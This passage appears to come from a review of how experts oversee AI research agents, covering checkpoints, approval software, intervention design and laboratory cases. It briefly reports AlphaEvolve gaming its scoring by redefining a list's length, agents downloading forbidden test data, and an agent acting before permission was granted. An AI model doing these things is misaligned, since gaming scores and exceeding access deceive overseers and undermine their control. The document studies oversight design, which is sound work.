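Bäuerle and colleagues use the term *intentmaking* for this process, in which people discover and refine their goal by working with the system. Gulati and colleagues' finding that agents should learn the goal early applies less well here, because in their tasks someone already knew the missing goal and could have supplied it at the start. The mathematicians often couldn't state precisely what they wanted until they had seen some results. One deliberately spent little time on the first description because it was easier to see what the system guessed and then correct it.

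This approach works when a wrong guess wastes little time. The mathematicians relied heavily on small-scale tests before launching a full search. A flaw caught in a test wasted a few minutes instead of the days of computing it could waste in a full search. They checked a running search several times on the first day to make sure it was working, then daily or less often. They mainly looked at the scores and at pictures of the solutions, because a single program could be more than 1,000 lines long.

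A rising score could still be misleading because of reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without getting closer to the real goal. In one search, AlphaEvolve created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length. Another mathematician said that when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The advisor in the Argonne laboratory would miss this problem because it responds to declining performance. The mathematicians found such cases by inspecting the solutions, then closed the loophole and started again. A separate AI agent checked each set-up for known loopholes before the search began, but new ones still appeared.

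Frequent restarts also overloaded participants, who accumulated dozens of slightly different searches and had trouble telling them apart. One participant had to open each search to remember what had changed. Counting only the AI's requests therefore leaves out part of an expert's workload, because experts also have to keep track of their own corrections.

The mathematicians published several papers based on their results, which is good evidence that people can do useful research this way. It is weaker evidence that they stepped in at the best times, because nobody worked on the same problems under a different schedule. Google DeepMind both built the system and studied its users, and its staff helped them with problems during the study. A mathematician without that help might have needed more restarts or given up on some searches.

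### Correcting a lemma and extending a theorem

Experts can correct errors most easily when they already know what the result should be. Emami and colleagues describe a complexity theorist, someone who studies how hard problems are for computers to solve, who had a theorem but had never found time to publish it. The theorist asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro to plan and draft the paper, and the model expanded the proofs and explanations over eight prompts.

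Early on, the theorist noticed that the draft left out relevant earlier work and that one lemma, a smaller result used in the main proof, rested on a false assumption. The theorist corrected the assumption before the paper was complete. Otherwise, a well-written paper might have contained an invalid proof. Emami and colleagues conclude that the same process would probably have failed without someone able to recognise the error.

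The error was unusually easy to catch because the theorist already knew the result, could check the argument on the page and needed no laboratory to test the correction. This is also only one account from a collection by Woodruff and colleagues (2026), so it doesn't show how many false assumptions experts miss in similar work.

Experts have a harder task when the AI produces something they had not considered. *A Human–AI Theorem Connecting Spontaneous and Field-Induced Mechanisms of Collective Behavior* (Yin, 2026) describes a physics project where this happened. The project studied chains of spins, which can be pictured as small arrows that influence each other's direction. The theorem shows that a chain in which each arrow interacts with its neighbour and with the arrow two places away can be rewritten exactly as a simpler chain, in which each arrow interacts only with its neighbour and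 with an outside field.

The main idea is to describe each arrow relative to the one before it. If Sᵢ is an arrow in the original chain, σᵢ is the new description of the arrow after it, and z is a fixed direction, then

Sᵢ · Sᵢ₊₁ = z · σᵢ

Sᵢ · Sᵢ₊₂ = σᵢ · σᵢ₊₁

The dot product measures how closely two arrows align. The first equation turns an interaction between neighbours into the effect of a field on one arrow. The second turns an interaction across two places into one between neighbours.

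In 1990, two physicists argued that nobody could derive this directly for arrows in three dimensions, because the result of two rotations depends on their order. The AI avoided this obstacle with a construction based on reflections. The AI also found that the proof works for interactions of any mathematical form. Yin made the last extension, noticing that the interactions could differ from place to place along the chain. The proof needed no change because it deals only with the angles between the arrows.

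We can't tell from the order of events in one successful project whether Yin was right to hold back until the AI had produced a proof. An earlier suggestion might have steered the AI away from the useful construction, or it might have led to the general theorem sooner. Yin could also hardly have noticed that the proof covered more cases before there was a proof.

Yin argues that this way of working could make parts of the discovery process testable by experiment, and the project left a timestamped transcript of the conversation. Researchers could use such a transcript for a replay experiment, restoring the conversation to an earlier point, inserting the same human message at different times and letting the AI continue from each. The message would have to come from the transcript, because a physicist who knows the theorem can't contribute as if they didn't.

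Researchers would need to run each kind of replay many times, because a language model can continue the same conversation in different ways. If the AI found the theorem in 30% of replays with an early message and 60% with a late one, they would need about 40 replays of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need access to the original model, which companies often withdraw. Even then, the experiment would measure only when that one message works best, while a real expert would say something different at each stage.

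### Where people entered the laboratory work

Agents can't yet do most laboratory research without people, so people step in at more points than they do in mathematics. Dnews' *Γιατί η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη δεν μπορεί να κάνει καλή επιστήμη*, a Greek article on the two *Nature* papers about Robin and Co-Scientist, describes how the work was divided between people and agents.

Robin looked for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. It chose the candidate molecules and designed the experiments, and researchers carried them out and returned the results for it to analyse.

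With Co-Scientist, people were more involved in choosing what to pursue. According to Emami and colleagues, scientists set the objectives at the start and steered the system between rounds of a tournament in which agents propose, debate and improve hypotheses. Dnews reports that people also supplied information throughout the process and helped decide which hypotheses and approaches to prioritise. In one such decision, the oncologists chose five leukaemia drugs from thirty proposals.

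Running an experiment can also serve as an informal checkpoint. A researcher who prepares a test for Robin may notice an impossible dose or a missing comparison, even if nobody asked them to review the plan. Neither account shows how often this happened, but a self-driving laboratory that replaces the researcher with a robot loses this check unless it adds another.

The Robin team estimates that its process was about 200 times faster than conventional research. This compares the whole process with work done without Robin, so it is little help in judging what any human decision contributed. Co-Scientist's work on antibiotic resistance has a similar limit. In a few days, the system arrived at a hypothesis that scientists had reached, but not published, after nearly ten years of research. This is evidence that the system can find a good hypothesis, but it doesn't show how well people who didn't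 know the answer would have recognised that hypothesis among others.

### Failed projects and missing comparisons

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes how researchers built six agents using Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code and gave them four research ideas in machine learning. Three failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth led to a paper that passed review at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required an AI as the main author.

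The agents often lacked knowledge that an experienced researcher would take for granted. One used fixed data with Dreamer, a method that has to collect new data as it learns. Another chose a setting of 50,000, which was far too high for a project with only six hours of computing. In a third case, the agents went on to test a hypothesis even though their baseline, the system they were comparing against, performed 95% below established results, too poorly for any comparison to be meaningful.

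An expert could have caught at least the last two mistakes by looking at a single number in each case. The best time to check the setting was before the expensive run, and the baseline before the hypothesis test. A simple program could have compared the baseline with published results and alerted a person if the gap was too large. Other flaws, such as hypotheses too simple to support a conclusion, needed more judgement to catch. These agents used models from 2025, so newer ones may avoid some of the mistakes.

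Kirgis and colleagues tested newer agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), using questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original authors rejected both results. A different model tested on one of the questions had a similar outcome. Two projects are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that an agent can write the code and run the experiments without producing research that a specialist accepts. They also suggest that specialists should spend more of their time on what the results mean than on whether the code runs.

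Failures like these are probably much more common than the published accounts suggest. Suppose experts change the direction of 100 projects at a late stage and 20 of them succeed. If teams publish 80% of the successes and 10% of the failures, readers will see 16 successes and 8 failures. Two-thirds of the published projects will have succeeded, compared with a fifth of all the projects, and this would be true even if the late changes had no effect.

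Published successes may also leave out how much of the work people did. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) reports that an AI conference accepted three of the four papers submitted by Carl, an AI system from Autoscience Institute. The papers involved varying levels of human input, so the acceptance rate can't show what Carl would have achieved alone or which human contributions helped get the papers accepted.

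Experts tend to step in when a project is already in trouble, so collecting more records would not solve the problem by itself. Suppose stalled projects have a 10% chance of success without help and 30% with it, while smooth projects have a 60% chance without help. If experts help only the stalled projects, those projects succeed half as often as the others. Someone who compared only the final results would conclude that intervention does harm, although it tripled the stalled projects' chance of success. Researchers would have to compare the projects that experts helped with projects that had been in similar trouble but got no help.

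### What scientists want to check and decide

Project records rarely show what scientists wanted to check but couldn't. In November 2026, the research institute Ai2 published interviews with 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* groups their concerns under five headings: validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency.

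Several participants checked AI-generated answers against the original publications. They worried about confident answers with subtle mistakes, and about tools that retrieve only studies supporting a favoured hypothesis. They also wanted to know which sources an agent had left out, whether it had followed the requested method and what information it had used. Most of this isn't in the final answer. Software can list every file an agent opened, but only someone who knows the field can decide whether an omitted paper mattered.

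Participants wanted agents to protect sensitive information and use only the files the researcher had authorised. EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026) adds that some welcomed AI comments on their own manuscripts but had concerns about using AI to review someone else's unpublished work. A check after the task can't undo a privacy breach, so the researcher has to decide what the agent may open before it starts.

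Scientists also wanted a say in which tasks agents take on and how researchers evaluate them, but they disagreed on the limits. One biologist declined to use AI to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist saw potential in automating routine descriptions of methods and results. Some wanted stronger protection for data about people. A political scientist worried that restrictions on what AI systems may discuss could obstruct research into political violence or human rights abuses.

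A trainee may learn from doing a procedure that an experienced scientist already knows well and might hand over to AI to save time. One early-career biologist limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach future students.

The rule for a single decision point leaves out this benefit. In the earlier example, checking a late step lost about 40 minutes on average when the agent was wrong 10% of the time. If a trainee learned something from the check that saved an hour of later work, the check would instead gain about 20 minutes on average. A laboratory might therefore have a trainee check steps that an experienced scientist should skip, provided the trainee spoils no more of them than the scientist would.

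The Ai2 study was exploratory. According to EconoTimes, all 17 participants were researchers in the United States whom Ai2 found through a network from its earlier surveys. People who join such a network may be more interested in AI than most scientists, or more worried about it. The interviews are useful for finding concerns that developers have overlooked, but they can't show how common each one is. Some participants were also describing what they expected of more autonomous systems they had not yet used.

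Ai2's work with Providence, a US health system, gives a more practical example of why scientists want to keep some decisions. Its AutoDiscovery system, which looks for surprising patterns in data, produced hypotheses for Providence researchers. Ai2 reports that some looked statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense, and that the system became much more useful when the researchers added their own knowledge. Similarly, the expert in the biology project with DiscoveryAgent often had to rewrite the hypotheses. Both accounts come from the systems' developers, and neither measures how much the experts' contributions improved the results.

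### What scientists say and what they do

Scientists who want the option to intervene will not necessarily use it. In *From Overload to Insights* (2026), a study of AI support for analysing complex scientific data, participants were willing to rely on an agent when it cited its sources, explained what it was doing and let them step in. Its work was easier to review when they could read its plans in advance.

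These features make good intervention easier, but they could also make people less careful. Someone may trust an agent more because it has a stop button, then never look closely enough to know when to press it. Citations could also reassure people who don't open them. To find out whether this happens, a researcher would have to record how often participants followed the citations and how many planted errors they caught.

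Surveys show that many scientists use AI without feeling ready to supervise it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Charting a Course for AI in Science* cites a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers worldwide used AI tools in their work, up from 37% the year before. Only 27% thought they had adequate training, and 22% of US researchers expected AI to improve the quality of their work. The survey covered AI tools in general, so these figures are only a rough guide to how prepared scientists are to correct an agent.

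Industry leaders seem to expect the most from AI in work that produces documents. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* describes a 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders by the Pistoia Alliance, a life-sciences industry group. In it, 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory submissions and reporting, 13% in automating workflows and experiments, and 1% in the wet lab. Christian Baber of the Pistoia Alliance says that drug companies are converging on a firm rule that a person must look at an AI's output before it goes to a regulator.

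This rule puts a checkpoint just before the claim leaves the company. It is easy to enforce and can stop a false statement from reaching the regulator. Like any check on a finished claim, it comes too late to prevent wasted work on a badly designed experiment, so it suits AI that drafts reports better than agents that choose experiments.

A survey in the same article is a reason to be cautious about what people say about privacy. Sapio Sciences, a company that sells laboratory software, surveyed 150 bench scientists and found that 45% used public AI tools through personal accounts to make up for shortcomings in their electronic notebooks. The company has an interest in reporting dissatisfaction with existing notebooks, and the figure doesn't show whether anyone entered confidential data. The Ai2 interviews were also with different scientists. Still, a laboratory that asked its staff only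 about their principles could miss what they do when the approved tool is inconvenient.

Predictions about future work have a similar weakness. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, the computational biologist Natasha Latysheva expects scientists to start the day by reviewing what their agents did overnight and redirecting them. This would batch the reviews, with a long gap between them. If an agent guessed how to resolve an important ambiguity at nine in the evening, the scientist might find twelve hours of analysis based on that guess the next morning.

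## Designing systems so that critical decisions stay steerable

If an agent guesses wrong overnight, a scientist who corrects the guess in the morning can't recover the work built on it. The agent could have stopped when it met the ambiguity, or saved its state so that the scientist could return to that point. But stopping leaves the agent idle, and a saved state helps only if somebody notices the mistake. A team therefore has to choose which decisions to protect and how.

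### What makes a decision critical

A decision is critical if it meets at least one of these criteria:

- It is costly or impossible to reverse, such as using the last of a reagent or sending private data outside the laboratory.
- Much later work depends on it, as with the choice of a dataset or a comparison group.
- It turns on values or tacit knowledge. Values decide whether a cleaner process is worth a lower yield. Tacit knowledge is what experts know but have never written down, such as which instrument drifts on hot days.

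An error wastes more when the decision is hard to reverse or when later steps depend on it, so checking such a decision is worthwhile even at a lower probability of error. Decisions about values also need the expert, because they have no correct answer for the agent to find.

A decision can become critical during a project. Changing the solvent is minor when supplies are plentiful but serious when only one bottle is left. A fixed list of critical decisions will miss this, so the software should also track how much material is left and how many later steps depend on each choice.

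A team can also make a decision less critical. If it keeps back a third of a scarce sample, a wrong choice no longer ends the project. This leaves only two-thirds of the material for the first attempt, but it works even when the expert misses the error.

### Approved but not steerable

An expert can approve a decision without having had a real chance to change it. Suppose an agent asks a chemist to approve a reaction that will start in two hours. The chemist sees the request after 90 minutes and needs 20 minutes to read the plan and another 30 to correct it. The chemist could approve the plan 10 minutes before the reaction starts, but couldn't finish correcting it until 20 minutes after. For a critical decision, the agent should wait for an answer instead of treating silence as consent.

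An expert may also see the request early enough but be unable to follow it. If a plan has 60 steps and doesn't mark the unusual ones, the expert may be tempted to approve it quickly. Some interfaces offer only "approve" and "deny", so an expert who wants to change one number has to reject the whole plan.

The workplace can also discourage experts from intervening. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that many employees will reject an AI's result only if their organisation supports them in doing so. A junior chemist who expects blame for every delay will probably approve a doubtful experiment, however good the interface is.

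### Approval before physical or irreversible actions

The most direct protection is software that blocks certain actions until a person approves them. This software has to be separate from the agent, because an agent can misread or ignore an instruction to ask first.

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for self-driving laboratories, proposes a sequence of checks for each physical operation. When the agent requests an operation, the software reserves the equipment and records its current state. It simulates the whole operation and tests the result against safety limits before sending the command, then confirms that the equipment has reached the intended state. If a check fails, the software stops the operation and logs the reason.

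Some physical decisions come too fast for human approval, so *Safe-SDL* also includes a controller that changes the agent's commands as little as safety requires. For a heater, one version of its rule is

heating rate ≤ γ · (temperature limit − current temperature)

where γ sets how cautiously the heater approaches the limit. Suppose the limit is 80°C and γ is 0.2 per minute. At 70°C, the heater may warm by at most 2°C a minute, so if the agent asks for 5°C, it gets 2°C. At 79°C it may warm by only 0.2°C a minute. The chemist has to approve the limit, but not each adjustment.

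This protection fails if the limit is wrong, the temperature sensor is faulty or the simulation leaves out a side reaction. *Safe-SDL* supports its proposals with theory and examples from existing systems, which is weaker evidence than a trial comparing laboratories that adopt the proposals with laboratories that don't. Required approval also fails when it covers too many actions. Claude Code's users approved 97% of requests for single actions, and a chemist who had to approve every injection might soon do the same.

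### An agent that works within approved limits

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, from November 2026, avoids this by requiring one approval per campaign, a series of measurements with a single aim. Its agent can use an instrument that separates and identifies the chemicals in a sample, but only through software that checks every request.

| Permission | What it covers |
|---|---|
| None needed | Reading the project's records, searching the literature, analysing data, writing up results, preparing forms |
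| One approval for the campaign | Choosing and submitting samples, repeating failed measurements, ending the campaign |
| A switch that the researcher turns on | Registering a plate of samples, submitting a single measurement outside a campaign |
| Never allowed | Approving a campaign, exceeding its limits, deleting records, altering the log of its own actions |

The approval covers the objective, the method, the samples the agent may use, the volume of each injection and the maximum number of injections. The researcher can withdraw approval at any time. An emergency stop blocks further requests, but an injection already under way finishes.

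In the trial, chemists prepared 28 small wells, 24 with different conditions for making a dye and four as controls. The agent chose the order of measurement, identified failed samples and ranked the conditions. Its longest period without a message from the researcher lasted almost eight and a half hours, during which it submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. If each submission had needed approval, the researcher would have had to answer 13 requests or leave the instrument idle.

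The software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls. The agent tried to act without the necessary permission in only one case, when it requested an injection before the researcher had turned on the switch. After the refusal, it posted the request for the researcher to review. Two other refusals stopped it from creating a campaign that already existed, and the remaining nine prevented problems such as duplicate submissions and conflicts over the instrument. The trial is therefore good evidence that the software can keep a queue orderly, but it hardly tested how well the limits hold when an agent tries to exceed them.

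About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to have every well measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went straight into the campaign record, bypassing the approval step. The change did no harm, and the campaign used exactly 20 injections. But people will work around a control that doesn't allow legitimate changes, and the same workaround could let through a change that nobody has considered.

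In the campaign, the team never tested the emergency stop, the ordinary stop button, or a condition that would automatically pause the work for human review. The checks also don't assess chemical hazards, so they would allow a dangerous experiment if it stayed within the approved limits.

The limit on injections was a scientific decision as well as a safety measure. In simulations with eight or more injections, the agent usually measured the best condition at about its seventh injection. When it had enough injections for all 28 wells, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best condition at its 21st. The 28-well result comes from a single simulated campaign and may not be typical, but a researcher who treats the limit as a formality may unintentionally change how the agent searches.

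### Checkpoints where the objective changes

An expert's approval covers a particular objective, so the agent should return to the expert when the objective changes. The agent can keep a written statement of its aim, its measure of success and the claims it may make. If the agent proposes to edit any of these, software can stop the work and show the expert the old and new versions side by side.

The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve often changed their scoring rules after seeing results, so approving the rules once at the start would not have been enough. In *AutoResearchClaw*, eight stops at phase boundaries did no better than three checkpoints, which suggests that the end of a phase is not in itself a good reason to stop. Neither study compared checkpoints at changes of objective with checkpoints at other points, so the main argument for checking when the objective changes is that much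 of the later work depends on it.

A program that checks the written objective for changes will miss drift that happens without anyone editing it. The economist who used DiscoveryAgent, for example, wanted a description, but the agents kept moving towards causal claims. A second model could compare each new hypothesis with the original brief, although it might misinterpret the brief in the same way.

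*EurekAgent* (Xin, Siow and colleagues, 2026) places a similar stop at the start. The system prepares the software and tests the scoring before the search begins, and the agent can ask a person for clarification if the task is ambiguous or the set-up is broken. This prevents a long search for the wrong thing, but only if the agent detects the ambiguity.

### A budget for pause requests

A team can protect the expert's attention by limiting how many times an agent may pause the work to ask for help. The agent then has to save its requests for the questions where an answer would make the most difference. A threshold like SmartPause's determines which questions qualify.

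The threshold should be strict enough to leave some of the budget unused in most projects. Suppose the budget is six requests per project and requests arise at random. If the threshold lets through six on average, about 39% of projects will need more than six. If it lets through four on average, about 11% will.

Once the agent has used up its budget of questions, it needs a rule for what to do when another one comes up. It can work on something else until the next checkpoint, or make a choice that is easy to reverse and mark it for review. Safety alarms should never count towards the budget.

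None of the experiments has tested a fixed budget of requests with scientists. In the benchmark by Trinh and colleagues, the best model's questions on the database tasks addressed a real gap 54% of the time. At that rate, an agent might waste about three of six requests. A budget also doesn't help when the agent is confident but wrong.

### Grouping minor questions

Many questions don't justify a pause, such as whether to round a measurement or which of two equivalent software packages to use. The agent can choose a reversible option, continue working and add the question to a list that the expert reads once a day. For each question, the agent should record what it chose and which later steps depend on that choice.

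The calculation for an expert with eight requests a day suggested that answering them in two batches would save an hour, but no study has measured this for scientists who supervise agents. In that calculation the agents had other work while they waited. Here they continue from their own guesses, so more steps may depend on a guess the longer the question waits. A question that was minor at 9 a.m. may have twenty steps depending on it by 4 p.m. The software should therefore turn a listed question into a pause request when the number of dependent steps passes a set limit.

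A long list can also hide a serious question among trivial ones. It would help to sort the questions by how much work depends on each one, and to leave out those whose answers have never changed anything.

### Saved states that allow a return

If the agent saves its work at each decision point, an expert who finds a mistake late can return to that point instead of starting again. EurekAgent's agents save each version of a solution in Git, a system for tracking versions of files, with a note of what changed. The software also records how much time each stage has used, so an interrupted run can resume with the time it has left.

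DiscoveryAgent's researchers relied on a saved state after their agents downloaded forbidden test data. Without one, they might have had to discard the first five rounds as well.

A saved state is most useful with a record of which decisions depend on which. Suppose an expert changes the twelfth of 40 decisions, and nine of the 28 later decisions depend on it. The record lets the agent repeat only those nine, instead of repeating all 28 or guessing which ones the change affects.

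Physical work limits this approach. *Safe-SDL* includes a rollback for failed operations, modeled on the way databases can cancel an unfinished transaction. A laboratory can return a robot to its starting position, but it can't recover a reagent that has reacted. The nearest equivalent to a rollback is to keep part of each sample. Even on a computer, returning to an earlier state doesn't retract an email or make leaked data private again.

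### Summaries with evidence on demand

An expert at a checkpoint needs a short account of the work and a quick way to check any part of it. EurekAgent's overview screen shows how the score has changed, the best solutions and the budget used, and the expert can open the full transcript of any session. In the error-finding study with DiscoveryAgent, reviewers who had the saved record and an audit agent found many more planted errors, which supports giving experts this kind of access. Xin and colleagues measured how well their system solved problems but didn't test its oversight features separately.

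*Safe-SDL* recommends highlighting anomalies and decision points and leaving out routine information, because people lose vigilance when they monitor too much data. But the software may treat an error as routine and leave it out. For example, a rising score looks like progress on an overview screen even when the agent has found a way to cheat, as happened to some of the mathematicians.

A summary is safer if ordinary software compiles part of it from the logs. That part could list the data the agent excluded, the runs that failed and every change to the method. The agent can then explain these items but can't leave them out of the summary.

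### Interruption at any time and intervenability

Planned stops can't cover every problem, so the expert also needs a way to step in unasked. In EurekAgent, a person can send a message to any running session. This only helps if someone is watching, and it helps little if stopping the agent is so much trouble that people avoid it.

Herrmann's book chapter on *intervenability*, posted in July 2026, describes what a system needs to make intervention practical. Herrmann defines an intervention as a temporary change to what an automated system does. It affects only a limited period or a single case, and then the system resumes its normal work. An emergency stop, by contrast, shuts the system down, and a reconfiguration changes it permanently.

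Herrmann illustrates this with automatic braking in trucks. When a car joins the motorway just ahead, the system may brake unnecessarily, so some drivers switch it off and occasionally forget to switch it back on. A button could prevent this by suspending automatic braking for a set time, then restoring it and alerting the driver. The same arrangement could help a chemist who takes control of a robot for ten minutes.

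Herrmann ranks interventions by how much planning they require. The laboratory examples in the table are illustrative.

| Level | What the person does | Laboratory example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interrupts the system or rejects a result, then lets it resume | Holds the next sample until a colleague has finished with the instrument |
| 2 | Takes over or changes one decision | Chooses the next sample by hand |
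| 3 | Changes data, a limit or a rule for the current case | Accepts a weaker signal for one faint sample |
| 4 | Changes a setting to see what happens | Raises a pump's alarm limit, with a spare ready, to see whether the warnings were right |
| 5 | Changes a setting for a future period or type of case | Allows only short measurements over the weekend |
| 6 | Changes several linked processes | Delays both synthesis and measurement until a reagent arrives |

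An interface should support the levels that suit the work. It should show when an intervention begins and ends, who is in control and what the effects may be. It should also record the reason for each intervention and let people undo it. If people keep making the same intervention, the team should change the system permanently. The dye campaign ran into trouble at level 3 because the researcher could stop the agent but had no proper way to change its limits.

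The levels come from a psychological theory of how people plan actions, and no experiment has confirmed that each level takes more effort than the one before. Herrmann acknowledges that nobody has built a complete interface of this kind, so there is no direct evidence that it would improve decisions. The chapter is more useful as a checklist for finding what an existing system lacks.

### Repairing a robot from a distance

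In a self-driving laboratory, an expert may know what to do but be unable to do it because the robot has stopped and nobody is in the building. If a robot drops a vial at 11 p.m. and the first person arrives at 8 a.m., the laboratory loses nine hours and a sample may spoil.

Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, tested whether people could repair such faults by remote control. Six men with little experience of this guided a robot arm while watching through a camera on its wrist. They had to finish moving a vial after an interruption, replace a missing holder or pick up a fallen vial.

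Wu and colleagues compared two ways to control the arm. In one, a single knob controlled every movement. In the other, separate keys controlled two of the rotations. Over 86 trials, the success rate was 70.5% with the single knob and 80.4% with the separate keys. Chance could easily explain this difference. The evidence on speed is stronger, because all six people were faster on average with the separate keys, by about 26 seconds overall.

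For a laboratory that would otherwise lose a night, one failed repair in five could matter much more than 26 seconds. Failures included collisions and overextending the arm, either of which could do further damage. The participants also knew what had gone wrong, whereas an operator in a real laboratory would first have to work that out from the camera's limited view.

A second experiment suggests that practice is important. Eight people steered the arm around obstacles to line up its camera with a marker. Fewer than half succeeded in their first two attempts, but all succeeded in their sixth. Laboratory staff who first try the controls during a real fault may therefore make their worst attempts on valuable samples. An hour of practice on empty vials would be an easy precaution.

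### A four-week project with 40 decisions

The following illustrative project combines these design choices. A chemistry group gives an agent four weeks to find a better way to make a drug ingredient. The group has only 5 grams of the starting material, which took a colleague two months to prepare. It divides the project's 40 decisions as follows.

| How the expert is involved | Decisions | Examples | Expert time |
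|---|---|---|---|
| Four checkpoints of 45 minutes | 8 | The objective, the use of the starting material, the final claim | 3 hours |
| Up to six pause requests of 15 minutes | 6 | An unexpected by-product, two repeats that disagree | 1.5 hours |
| Four weekly audits of 30 minutes | 12 | Three of the agent's own decisions each week, mostly chosen at random | 2 hours |
| None | 14 | The order of measurements, the format of the data | 0 |

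This plan takes at most 6.5 hours of the expert's time, whereas approving all 40 decisions at 15 minutes each would take 10 hours. The difference grows if the expert needs ten minutes to resume their own work after each interruption. With its 14 interruptions, the plan would then take at most about 8.8 hours, while 40 separate approvals would take about 16.7 hours.

Each checkpoint covers two critical decisions, so each decision gets over 22 minutes instead of 15:

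1. On the first day, the expert decides how to weigh yield against purity and which hazardous reagents to rule out.
2. At the end of the first week, before any of the starting material has reacted, they review the experimental design and decide how much of it to hold back.
3. In the third week, they choose the reaction to repeat on a larger scale and approve its safety plan.
4. At the end, they decide what the group will claim and which failed conditions it will report.

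The agent stops and waits at each checkpoint, and it saves its state after every decision. Minor questions go on a list that the expert reads during the weekly audit.

Suppose the agent is wrong on 10% of the 40 decisions, or four in total, and the expert catches 70% of the errors they review. If the expert had to approve every decision, they would catch 2.8 errors on average. Under the plan, they would catch about one error before it took effect and another 0.8 in the audits, up to a week late. Requiring approval for every decision would catch about one more error but add three and a half hours of review. That advantage would disappear if approving 40 decisions in a row reduced the expert's catch rate to about 46%.

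These figures apply if the agent's pause requests are no better than random at finding errors. If two of its six requests were about real errors, the plan would catch about 2.2 errors in total, most of them in time.

The most likely serious failure is that nobody recognises an important decision as critical. Suppose that in the second week the agent compares yields by adding a fixed amount of a reference chemical to each sample. The reference reacts with one of the reagents, which makes that reagent's yields look too high. The agent is confident, so it doesn't ask the expert. If the audits choose decisions at random, there is a 46% chance that they include this one and about a 32% chance that the expert finds the error. If the error is missed, the group may use most of its remaining starting material on the wrong reaction.

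One remedy is to have the agent list, at the third checkpoint, the earlier choices its recommendation depends on. The expert could then spend part of the 45 minutes on the reference chemical. This would not catch every such error, because the agent might not identify every assumption it had made.

### How much involvement to keep

Some researchers expect the best number of people in the loop to fall as AI improves. Xin and colleagues say a well-designed system should suppress "high-friction human oversight" as well as reward hacking. They compare an agent to a capable PhD student, who needs accurate feedback and a mentor but not minute-by-minute instructions. Their system improved on the best published results for three mathematical problems, at an average cost of under $17 in model use.

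Each of those problems has an automatic score, so a computer could do much of the checking that an expert would do elsewhere. Xin and colleagues still want people to choose the directions and measures of success and to supervise the validity of the results, so their argument is mainly against frequent intervention in the search itself. Vaccaro and colleagues lend it some support, finding that adding a person tends to lower accuracy when the AI alone outperforms the person alone.

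Others want scientists to stay closely involved. Leonel, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, argue that keeping people present is less of a difficulty than enabling them to engage meaningfully with systems they find hard to understand. They worry about safety, responsibility and the relevance of scientists to society. *OmniScientist* (2025) builds on a related view of science as a social activity. Its system lets researchers work alongside agents and records who contributed each idea, dataset and result.

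Close involvement can be worthwhile even when the expert doesn't improve today's result. A scientist who no longer analyses data may be unable to recognise a bad analysis five years later, when the agent makes a rare but serious mistake. It also seems unfair to hold someone responsible for a decision they couldn't understand or change, even if they signed off on it. Leonel and colleagues raise these concerns in an opinion article, which gives reasons to investigate the risk but doesn't measure it.

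Better AI would weaken some reasons for expert involvement more than others. If an agent's error rate on an important early step fell from 10% to 1%, below the 3.5% threshold in the earlier example, routine checks of that step would no longer be worthwhile. The chemists would still need to choose between yield and purity, because greater accuracy doesn't determine what they should value.

*Safe-SDL* proposes to give an agent more freedom gradually. After a long run of operations without an incident, typically hundreds, the agent would move from constant human monitoring to independent work within strict limits. After an incident, it would lose some of that freedom until people had found and corrected the cause. But 300 operations without an incident are still compatible with a true incident rate of up to about 1%, which may be acceptable for failed measurements but not for toxic spills. A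 clean record on routine work is also weak evidence of safety in unfamiliar experiments, and a new version of the model may behave differently.

Scientists may need a separate way to maintain their skills, because approving an agent's analyses gives them little practice in doing their own. A laboratory could have each scientist analyse one dataset in ten from scratch, before seeing the agent's version. This would take more time than approving the agent's work, but it would keep the scientist in practice and give the laboratory an independent check. The laboratory could also plant a few errors in the agent's other analyses to test whether scientists who keep practising catch more of them than those who only supervise.
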